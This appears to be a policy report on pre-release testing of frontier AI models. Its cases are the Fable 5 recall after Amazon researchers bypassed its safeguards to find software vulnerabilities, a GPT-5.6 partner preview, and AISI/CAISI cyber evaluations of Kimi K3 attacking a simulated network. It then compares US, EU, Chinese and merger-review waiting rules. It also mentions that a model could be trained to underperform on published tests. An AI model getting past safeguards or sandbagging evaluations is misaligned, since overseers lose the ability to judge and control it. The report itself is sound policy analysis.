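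Outsiders had tested Fable 5 before the launch. The US government, AISI and several private organizations joined Anthropic's own staff in attacking the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None of them found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of the abilities the safeguards are meant to block. A source close to the company told Axios, for *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch date several times and that the government had not objected. In a Reuters story carried by Dawn, a person also close to the company made the stronger claim that the government had approved the release.

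On the night of Thursday, June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by its own researchers, who had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. One official told Axios that officials then spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side remembers a 1 p.m. call in which officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. The Commerce Department's order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

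### The government's reasons

The order required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not explain in his letter why this was necessary, according to Bloomberg's account in the News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited a legal ground, the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to Reuters' report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

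Unnamed officials and sources gave other reasons. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one person who said the administration suspected that a China-linked group had already accessed Mythos. Officials also complained about how Anthropic had responded to the warning. One accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, while a source close to Anthropic replied that the company had never refused to fix anything.

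In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. If the order was a response to Amazon's report, anyone checking the report had less than a day between the first call and the order. Outside testers had spent weeks on the safeguards before release, but the recall followed a much quicker look at one new finding.

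The legal tool was also a poor fit for the problem. The order covered only foreign nationals, though a technique for getting past safeguards works just as well for Americans. It shut everyone out because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had consistently held that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and that three advisory opinions saying so were still on its website. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the department's apparent reading of the rules "a considerable stretch". An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23 to have the order set aside. A reviewer who wants a recall can't be sure that this power would survive in court.

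### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic argued that the bypass had not given anyone a new ability. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities when it gave them the tasks from Amazon's report. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too.

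This comparison is a good way to estimate the added harm, but Anthropic ran it itself and badly needed this result. Reproducing what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5 also doesn't show how much more the technique could have produced. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the model's unique cyber abilities, but officials told FOX Business that it had opened up the full abilities of the more advanced model.

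Katie Moussouris, the only outside expert named in these accounts, sided with Anthropic. Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had received Amazon's report from Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. She thought the government's response was far out of proportion to the report.

Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed on what makes a bypass serious. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four criteria:

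- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could find it

Anthropic's defense of Fable 5 was mostly about the first criterion, and the officials' complaint was mostly about the second. With a shared scale, both sides would have known on June 12 which facts to look for, though the scale would not have settled those facts.

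### How Fable 5 came back

In a second letter, on June 26, Lutnick let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. He wrote that he could change the list of organizations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

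By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, CAISI's opinion of the old safeguards does little to explain why the model had to stay offline for more than two weeks. The model's return also depended on Anthropic's promises to work with the government on protocols for future models and to report malicious activity, and Lutnick kept the right to bring back the license requirement, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

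The Fable 5 case is good evidence that a finding after release can still lead to changes in a hosted model. The shutdown was complete less than five hours after the order, and the repair reached every user at once. But customers had only three days to come to depend on the model, so the case is weak evidence of how hard it would be to withdraw one after six months.

It is weaker evidence for a deployment hold. A hold until the government's testers finished might well have ended before June 9, since they had already tested the safeguards and the government reportedly had no objection. A company that was not an official reviewer made the new finding within about two days of the launch. Giving Amazon and similar companies the model a week before the public might have revealed the bypass sooner.

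### GPT-5.6: a preview for 20 organizations

OpenAI's next release began with such a preview. On June 24, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government had asked the company to release the model first to a short list of trusted partners. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came out of talks with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. The preview opened on June 26, the same day Lutnick let some organizations use Mythos 5 again.

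It is unclear how much control the government had over the list. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", but OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet* relays a Bloomberg report that there were 20 partners. If officials could refuse a customer, they had a power that no AI testing law had given them, but if they only received the list, OpenAI still made the decisions.

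Because the preview had so few users, OpenAI could still change the safeguards or postpone the public release, and hardly anyone would notice. An automated search for universal jailbreaks had already used more than 700,000 hours of processor time, and OpenAI planned to have outside experts continue attacking the safeguards during the preview. It also wanted to learn whether the safeguards interfered with legitimate work.

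However, a preview with twenty vetted partners is a limited test. The partners have little reason to misuse the model, and they will try fewer things with it than millions of users would. Restricting access reduces harm, but it also leaves fewer people to find faults. The choice of partners matters a good deal, because a bank that uses the model to write software will reveal less about its safeguards than a security team that spends the fortnight trying to break them.

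OpenAI accepted the preview but objected to making it the normal procedure, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others. OpenAI said it went along because this was the best route to a wide release within weeks. The Fable 5 order, two weeks old by then, probably made the request harder to refuse. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the voluntary path in June's Executive Order 14409. One person familiar with the events had described the result to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime".

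The public release followed on July 9. McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, had reported that OpenAI expected the preview to last a couple of weeks, so it ended roughly on schedule. Neither OpenAI nor the government had announced in advance which tests had to be complete or what result would prevent the model's release. The preview may have ended because the reviewers had finished and were satisfied, or because the two weeks were over. The case shows that a developer can stage a release at a government's request with a short delay, but it doesn't show that the delay improved the review.

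### Kimi K3: tested four days before the weights came out

Moonshot opened Kimi K3 as a hosted model on July 16 and promised to publish the weights by July 27. Britain's AISI explained in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that it planned to run its usual cyber tests once the weights were public. On July 23, before the weights were public, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published their first results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only selected tests because of how the model was hosted.

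The first test was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far the model gets in turning each one into a working attack. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% overall, against 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks. Kimi K3 did not reach code execution in any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models reached it in 20 on average.

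In the second test, Kimi K3 attacked a simulated company network of about 20 machines, starting with access to the network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models in earlier tests had completed it in six and seven of ten attempts.

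The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it a way in. The test used a simulated network with no defenders and a deliberate route through it, and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. That would be a serious fault in a hosted model, but it matters less once the weights are public.

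Moonshot published the weights on July 27, as it had promised. The model is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. It is far too large for an ordinary home computer, but a hosting company or a well-funded criminal group could run it.

### Would the findings have justified a hold?

The argument against delaying Kimi K3 is that the model was well behind others already on the market. Four closed models available to the public had completed the same network attack, the best of them much more reliably, so a delay would not have kept that level of ability from the public.

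But the testers had switched off the US models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, and the public versions have those safeguards on. GLM-5.2 is the better comparison for an attacker who wants a model with no safeguards. Kimi K3 clearly outperformed it, but it is hard to tell by how much from ten attempts. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate is 10%, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once, although in a real network the failed attempts might alert the defenders.

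These findings alone would not have justified withholding the weights indefinitely. A hold of a few weeks is easier to defend, mainly because the testers had estimated Kimi K3's overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone and had not yet assessed biology or chemistry. A hold is also most valuable, by the earlier calculation, when the weights are going to be published.

Waiting would have helped only if the testers had also received better access. AISI had planned to do its fuller testing after the weights became public, so withholding them from everyone, including AISI, would have delayed the review too. Moonshot would have had to give the testers a private copy or a hosted version without the same restrictions. Even then, they might not have found more. AISI's list of posts had no fuller assessment of Kimi K3 by late October, three months after the weights came out.

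The joint assessment was not moot as information, because it gave companies with small, poorly defended networks four days' warning before anyone could download the model, and the warning remained useful afterwards. It also arrived in time for Moonshot to change its plans for publishing the weights, but there is no sign that the testers asked the company to.

### The three cases compared

| Model | Date of release | Date of finding | What the developer could still change | What changed |
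|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June 9, to the public | June 11, Amazon's report to officials | Access and safeguards for every user | Withdrawn on June 12; back on July 1 with a new classifier |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26, to about 20 partners; July 9, to the public | No finding known to have affected the release | Access, safeguards and the date of public release | Access widened; other changes unknown |
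| Kimi K3 | July 16, hosted; July 27, weights | July 23, joint assessment | Until July 27, whether to publish the weights; afterwards, nothing in downloaded copies | Weights published as planned |

The difference in outcome owes more to the US government than to what each developer could still change. When the Kimi K3 assessment came out, Moonshot could still have kept the weights back, just as Anthropic could still withdraw Fable 5. But the government had a legal tool it was willing to use against Anthropic, and it made no comparable attempt to stop Moonshot. The seriousness of the findings doesn't explain the difference well either. Officials shut down Fable 5 over a bypass whose importance is still in dispute, while Moonshot published Kimi K3 after two governments' testers had watched it complete a network attack. But the model behind Fable 5 was much more capable than Kimi K3, so a wide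 bypass would have exposed more.

None of the three cases shows whether delaying release would have prevented harm. Nobody has published a count of attacks that used Fable 5 in its first three days or Kimi K3 since July, and we can't observe what would have happened if either developer had waited. The findings were also all about cyberattacks, where a test can show within hours whether an attack works. Tests for help with biological weapons can take weeks, so an early release could leave more of the review unfinished.

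The cases are also unusual in that they became public. If outside testers had found a serious fault in another model that summer and the developer had quietly fixed it before launch, the release would have looked ordinary.

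## Does any current law make an AI developer wait?

Among the regimes compared here, only China's makes a developer wait for officials before it opens a general-purpose AI service to the public. Developers in the United States and the European Union may have to publish or file documents around launch, and the EU can order a model off the market later. But neither the US nor the EU has a general rule against releasing a model while outside testers are still working. The US government has asked developers to wait anyway, and at least OpenAI has agreed.

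| Regime | What the developer provides, and to whom | When | Must the release wait for a reviewer? | What officials can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14409 | Access to the model, voluntarily, for federal agencies | Up to 30 days before partners get it | No | Nothing under the order itself |
| California, SB 53 | A report to the public | By the time of deployment | No | Seek fines of up to $1 million per violation |
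| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | A similar report | By the time of deployment | No | Seek fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Notice to the European Commission; a model report under the code of practice | Notice within two weeks of meeting the threshold; report by release, or 15 business days later | No | Evaluate, restrict, withdraw or recall the model; fine the developer |
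| China's generative AI rules | A security assessment and filing to the internet regulator | Before public launch | Yes, for public services | Order changes or suspend the service |

### Executive Order 14409

The closest thing to a federal waiting period in the United States is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Under the order, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking ability. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

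The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could hand over its model three days before the partners get it and still comply with the order. A developer that handed over nothing would also break no rule. The order doesn't set a standard for the model or require the reviewers to reach a decision, so the end of the 30 days has no set consequence.

Just Security notes that the order doesn't expressly state the purpose of the access, though press coverage suggests that officials would use the time to find and fix vulnerabilities before the public gets the model. If those vulnerabilities are in the country's own computer systems, the review could achieve its purpose without changing the model or the release date. Early release could still defeat that purpose, because attackers might get the model before defenders finished the repairs.

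The period of early government access got shorter during drafting. An early, unsigned draft would have made vetting mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. By May 20 the draft was voluntary, but it called for access at least 90 days before public release (Axios, *Scoop: Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models*, 2026). Industry sources cited in Gold's *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (2026) said many AI companies wanted a shorter period because models develop so quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic may have asked for 14 days, but the evidence is thin. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, repeats that figure from news reports and marks it as unconfirmed.

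The text changed from "at least" 90 days to "up to" 30, so the minimum fell from 90 days to none. But the 90 days ended at public release, while the 30 days end when the first partners get the model. If a developer gave the government the full 30 days and then ran a 13-day partner preview, like the one for GPT-5.6, officials would have had the model for 43 days before the public did.

Thirty days contain about 21 business days, roughly the time the EU's code of practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. Fourteen days would have been enough for the standard tier described in AISI's early account of its testing, but not for the elevated tier, which took several weeks. The full thirty-day window is therefore long enough for serious testing if the developer grants all of it and the reviewers are ready on the first day.

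### Is the American process really voluntary?

Section 3(c) of the order rules out reading that section as authority for mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of AI models. It does not rule out blocking a release by other means, because the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers in place. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that felt coerced could not sue under section 3(c) alone.

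*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the process is voluntary in name only. It treats the June export controls as contradicting section 3(c), which is legally doubtful because the department relied on a different power. The article makes a better case about how developers now behave. Altman posted that OpenAI had been planning an open launch of GPT-5.6 until the government asked for the preview. On July 8, the day before the public release, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. That phrase suggests OpenAI needed permission, although reporters may have used it loosely.

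Mondaq's legal commentary *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* concluded that the order does not make approval mandatory but appears intended to promote a similar result.

More evidence comes from a list of records that the government has refused to release. Bot Mutiny's blog post *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that in October the Office of the National Cyber Director described 28 of them as emails to AI companies, plus one Commerce Department letter, identifying trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model". The government said it withheld them because the names came from confidential customer lists that it had received for national security purposes. It seems that companies sent in lists of customers and officials replied with the names they had cleared. That fits Altman's account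 of approval "customer by customer" better than it fits OpenAI's milder public statement. The earliest record dates from June 25, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview began and about five weeks before the framework took its final form.

The list doesn't show how often officials refused a name, or what would have happened if a company had gone ahead anyway. But clearance could delay a release even without a formal hold. A developer whose first customers need clearance can't begin its partner stage until officials respond. The government has published no deadline for responding, so in principle the wait could be longer than 30 days.

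President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, used the Korean War-era Defense Production Act to make developers of the largest models report their training activities, how they protected the weights and the results of their safety tests. Developers didn't have to hand over the model or delay its release. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, according to Mondaq. Biden's order would have given officials information from a developer that didn't want to cooperate, which Trump's order cannot do. But officials can learn more from a cooperative developer under Trump's order, because they can test the model themselves.

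### A framework that nobody outside can read

The White House had finished the framework for these reviews by August 1 but has not published it. The order classified the hacking test but not the framework, and policymakers had expected to see the details, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed on White House meetings. They told Axios (*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the 30 days, the models would sit in high-security environments with detailed logs and limits on employees' access. Several parts of the administration would share the review. Companies also heard that they should submit models as close to public release as possible.

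A serious flaw found in the third week leaves the developer of a nearly finished model little time for repairs before the planned launch. A standstill would delay the launch, but under a voluntary framework the developer decides whether to wait, unless officials have some other way to insist on it.

The framework leaves out open models. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), it explicitly does not restrict them once developers have released them. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, told Axios that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3, since it depends on cooperation. That is a fair explanation for leaving out Chinese developers, who have little reason to volunteer, but not for leaving out American open-weight developers, who might. The framework is therefore weakest for open models, for which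 waiting would be most useful by the earlier calculation.

The companies involved have been relying largely on memory of the rules, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). They had commented on a draft, but officials didn't let them photograph or scan the final text at the meeting in early August. In September, Axios' sources still had basic questions about how to approach the government, who would review a model and which models counted. One described the definition as little more than an assumption that a company knows when it is making a frontier model.

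Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to obtain the framework on September 1. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, presents the group's case that the executive branch is choosing, without any legal authority, which companies can release their products. Officials don't need a statute to ask for voluntary access, so the objection depends on how much they pressure companies to agree. That is hard for outsiders to judge without seeing the framework.

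On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found. They include a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated July 31 and a draft executive order that the government cites as its record on legal authority. The government refused despite an agreement with the group in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In its letter, the government warned that unauthorized disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on that claim by early November.

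There is a good argument for keeping the hacking test secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on published tasks and an adversary could learn what American agencies can measure. The argument for keeping the timing rules secret is much weaker. Publishing how long a review lasts, who conducts it and what happens at the end would reveal little about the test and would let outsiders see whether a developer had released a model early. It might also settle whether a developer can share a covered model with a foreign government. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) lists that question as unanswered, and it directly affects AISI.

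The administration's separate AI accord with six companies has so far added auditing but no waiting period before a model's release. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the White House announced after a December 3 meeting that the companies would form an internal team and hire an external auditor, who would monitor model safety, by the end of the year. They would also have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. None of the dates Reuters lists depends on the release of a model.

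### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. A large developer's report must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

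The duty concerns disclosure, so a developer could truthfully report that outside testers had the model for four days, or that there were no outside testers, and release it the same morning. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification or copying, so a preview for selected customers would seem to trigger the report. Giving the model to outsiders mainly for evaluation does not trigger it, so developers can start outside testing before they publish a report.

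SB 53 can still make a developer's own promise to wait enforceable. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer promised in its framework to hold a model back until an outside review ended, releasing it earlier would break the law. But the developer decides what to promise, and it can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could therefore drop the promise shortly before a launch and publish its reasons afterwards.

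*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy, with companies designing and disclosing their own safety practices and government bodies getting the means to check their claims. This is sensible if officials don't yet know which tests a model should have to pass before release. It gives the public better information about rushed reviews but doesn't prevent them.

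New York came closer to a ban. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden a large developer to deploy a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The final text, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's approach and drops the prohibition. It also lowers the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

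The original version would not have imposed a deployment hold either. It named no reviewer and set no waiting period, so the developer would have been the first to judge whether its model was too dangerous. But the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, and an outside tester's early finding would have been useful evidence. A developer that released a model despite a tester's warning would have taken a much larger legal risk than it will under the final text.

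Ziosi counts Illinois as another state that has followed California. Its SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. An auditor can discover that a developer has been cutting reviews short, but may arrive months after a particular model has been released.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives regulators stronger powers than any American state law does, though most of them apply after release. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets well in advance, so the Commission can receive the notice while the model is still in training, long before its release.

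The developer must notify the Commission but does not have to wait for a reply. It can release the model the day after notifying, provided it has met the Act's other duties, which include evaluating the model, reducing its systemic risks and reporting serious incidents.

Once the relevant rules apply, the Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to complete a conformity assessment before putting a system on the market. In most cases, the provider will carry out the assessment itself. The Act has no equivalent requirement for general-purpose models.

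The code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, specifies some of the timing. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in other ways that it complies with the Act. Signatories agree to give the Commission's AI Office a model report by the time they place a model on the market. The report describes the model, the risks the developer assessed, the outside evaluations and the reasons for releasing the model. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report that includes those reasons.

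Suppose a developer releases a model on Monday, March 1, 2027, with an interim report. The full report could arrive as late as March 22, and the AI Office would then need time to read it. European users could therefore be using the model for three weeks before the regulator received its full safety report.

Signatories to the code agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and in most cases they must involve independent external evaluators in the assessment. But the code gives those evaluators no power to stop a launch, because the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable. The 20 business days are only guidance on adequate time. Charnock and colleagues' evidence of short reviews at leading developers suggests that this guidance has had little effect, though the evidence is mostly from before the Commission could enforce the Act against these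 developers.

The European Commission's powers to enforce the EU AI Act against model developers took effect on August 2, 2026. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

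None of this requires a developer to wait. Opening an evaluation doesn't suspend a launch. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so Article 93 reads most naturally as a power over models already on the market. The Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it acts, and the Act sets no deadline for finishing. The Commission would probably move much more slowly than the US government did against Fable 5, but a slower procedure would give the developer a better chance to contest a weak finding.

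Because the AI Office can recall a model, it still has more leverage than most AI reviewers. A developer that expects an evaluation after launch has some reason to answer the office's questions before launch. This leverage is greatest for hosted models, but the Act's systemic-risk rules also apply to open-weight models, unlike the American framework.

### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 15, 2023, come closest to making a developer wait before release. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and complete a filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. In practice, this covers chatbots for the general public. The provider submits its materials to the regulator's provincial office, which passes them to the national one. The provider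 can open the service to the public only after the filing succeeds.

In the early cases, companies did wait. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but didn't open it to everyone until August 31, when several Chinese companies launched with approval around the same time. The wait lasted more than five months, but the Interim Measures were in force for only the last two weeks of it, and Baidu may have used some of the time to improve the product.

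By the end of 2024 the CAC had counted 302 generative AI services with completed filings, 238 of them from that year. Its announcements list the services that succeeded but not processing times or the number of refusals, so it is hard to tell how long a typical developer waits or how often the review changes a product. The Interim Measures set no deadline for the decision. If the regulator doesn't respond, the service stays closed to the public, so a slow review delays the developer's release.

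The regulator looks for quite different risks from those AISI or CAISI tests for. The technical standard that Chinese regulators issued in February 2024 lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values" and including discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of privacy. It requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. A model could pass such a test and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The Chinese system shows that a government can make hundreds of AI services wait for a review, but it is weak evidence about whether waiting prevents the harms that AI safety testers worry about.

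The hold also has gaps. The Interim Measures exempt models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover internal use or services for foreign customers. They regulate services and don't clearly cover publishing a model's weights. A Chinese developer may therefore have to wait before opening a chatbot, which the regulator could later suspend, but has no clear duty to wait before publishing weights, which nobody can recall. An app that uses a model already on file can go through a simpler local registration, so the same review isn't repeated for every product built on the model.

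### India and Ireland: delay without a clear hold

On March 1, 2024, India's information technology ministry issued an advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or unreliable AI models to users in India. The advisory included no application procedure, criteria or deadline for a decision, and its legal force was doubtful. After the industry objected, a minister said that it was aimed at large platforms and that startups didn't need permission. On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory, dropping the permission requirement and asking platforms to label such models as possibly unreliable.

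The advisory lasted two weeks, too short a time to show whether a permission system would have worked. It was also vague, because almost any AI model is still under testing in some sense and is sometimes unreliable. A developer that wanted to comply would have had trouble working out whether the advisory applied to it and what it had to submit.

In June 2023, Google told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead privacy regulator in the EU, that it would launch its chatbot, Bard, in the EU that week. The commission responded that it had not received a detailed briefing or an assessment of the risks to people's data, and Google postponed the launch. Bard opened in the EU on July 13, about a month later, after Google had given users more information and more control over their data. Google also agreed to review the service and report to the commission after three months.

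Under the EU's data protection law, the commission could ask for a risk assessment, which a company must complete before it begins any processing of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk. If the assessment shows a high risk that the company can't reduce, the company must consult the regulator before it starts processing. The regulator then has up to eight weeks to give written advice. It can extend this period by six weeks and pause it while waiting for information. Nothing in the public record suggests that Bard went through this consultation, and the delay seems to have come from a request for missing documents.

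The commission also had the power to ban Google from processing personal data after a launch, so Google had good reason to settle the matter first. The case is encouraging for reviewers without a standstill, as long as they have a credible power to act later. But the commission was reviewing privacy, and much of that work was reading documents, which takes less time than finding out whether a model can help someone attack a network. The delay also protected only people in the EU. Google had opened Bard in the United States and Britain in March, and in about 180 countries and territories by May.

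## How do waiting periods stop companies from merging before review?

In the United States and the European Union, companies generally can't complete a large merger until competition officials have had time to examine whether the combined company could raise prices or shut out rivals. Until 1976, American companies could merge first and argue about it in court afterwards, and many did. Mergers are therefore one of the few fields where review with a compulsory wait can be compared with review without one.

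### Before 1976

El Paso Natural Gas was California's only out-of-state gas supplier when it bought Pacific Northwest Pipeline, a possible competitor that had looked for customers there. The Justice Department sued, and after seven years of litigation the Supreme Court ordered El Paso to sell the company "without delay", but the sale took another ten years. Baer (1996), then head of the competition bureau at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), described the case in a speech about the law that followed. He cited an estimate that El Paso made $10 million for each year it kept the company.

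Lawmakers worried about the "midnight merger", which closed before officials had heard of it. A case brought after closing took five or six years on average, and the buyer could collect the profits in the meantime. The buyer also moved staff, sold equipment and merged the two sales operations, which made the companies hard to separate again. The economist Kenneth Elzinga studied the remedies in such cases and judged about 90% of them unsuccessful or deficient. In three of the four cases that turned out well, the government had stopped the merger before it closed, and in the fourth the buyer had acquired only stock.

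The government's problem was mostly timing, since it eventually won about 90% of its merger cases in that period. Between 1956 and 1971 it challenged 167 mergers but asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order to stop a deal while the case continues, in only 50. Baer takes this to mean that officials learned of most of the others too late. That is probably right for many of them, but officials may have known of some in time and doubted that a judge would grant an injunction.

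In 1969, the FTC tried requiring companies to report planned mergers without making them wait to close. Officials learned about more deals, but companies had no reason to hand over documents quickly and could complete the merger before anyone had read them. The EU's AI Act similarly lets AI developers release a model whenever they like.

### The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 added a waiting period for deals above certain sizes, which the FTC updates every year. The buyer and the seller usually both file forms with the FTC and the Justice Department, and then must wait 30 days before closing the deal, or 15 if it is a cash offer to shareholders or a sale in bankruptcy.

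The two agencies first decide which of them will review the deal. According to Baer, this took more than 17 days on average in the early 1990s, before new procedures cut it to about ten. Until then, the reviewing agency had, on average, less than two weeks of the companies' 30-day wait to examine the deal.

The FTC says it can end the waiting period early, let it run out, or send both companies a "second request" for documents and data. After a second request, the companies can't complete the deal until they have "substantially complied" and then waited, typically, another 30 days. How long this stage lasts depends largely on how quickly they respond. Before 1976, the buyer already owned the other company during the investigation, so it benefited from answering slowly. Under the Act, a slow answer only delays the deal, and Baer says that officials get cooperation they rarely see when they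 investigate completed mergers.

If the agency still objects when the waiting period ends, it can negotiate changes or ask a federal judge for a preliminary injunction. If it does nothing, the companies can complete the merger. The original Senate bill, described in the Cato Institute's *Premerger Notification*, was stricter. It would have let the government stop a merger simply by certifying to a court that the public interest required delay until the court had decided whether the merger was legal. Under the Act as passed, the agency has to persuade a judge, so it needs a reasonably strong case by the time the wait ends.

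The expiry of a waiting period isn't approval, so the agencies can still sue years later. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. In 2020 it sued to undo both purchases, and it lost at trial in November 2025. The power to sue later is useful if new evidence appears, but the agencies then face the old problem again of separating companies that have combined their operations.

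### How reviewers get more time

During the first 30 days, a buyer can withdraw its filing and, one time only, resubmit it within two business days without paying a second fee. This starts a new 30-day period. If the buyer files on March 1, withdraws on March 30 and refiles on April 1, the wait lasts until about May 1. A buyer might accept this delay because the extra time may allow the agency to finish without a second request, which could delay the merger by many months.

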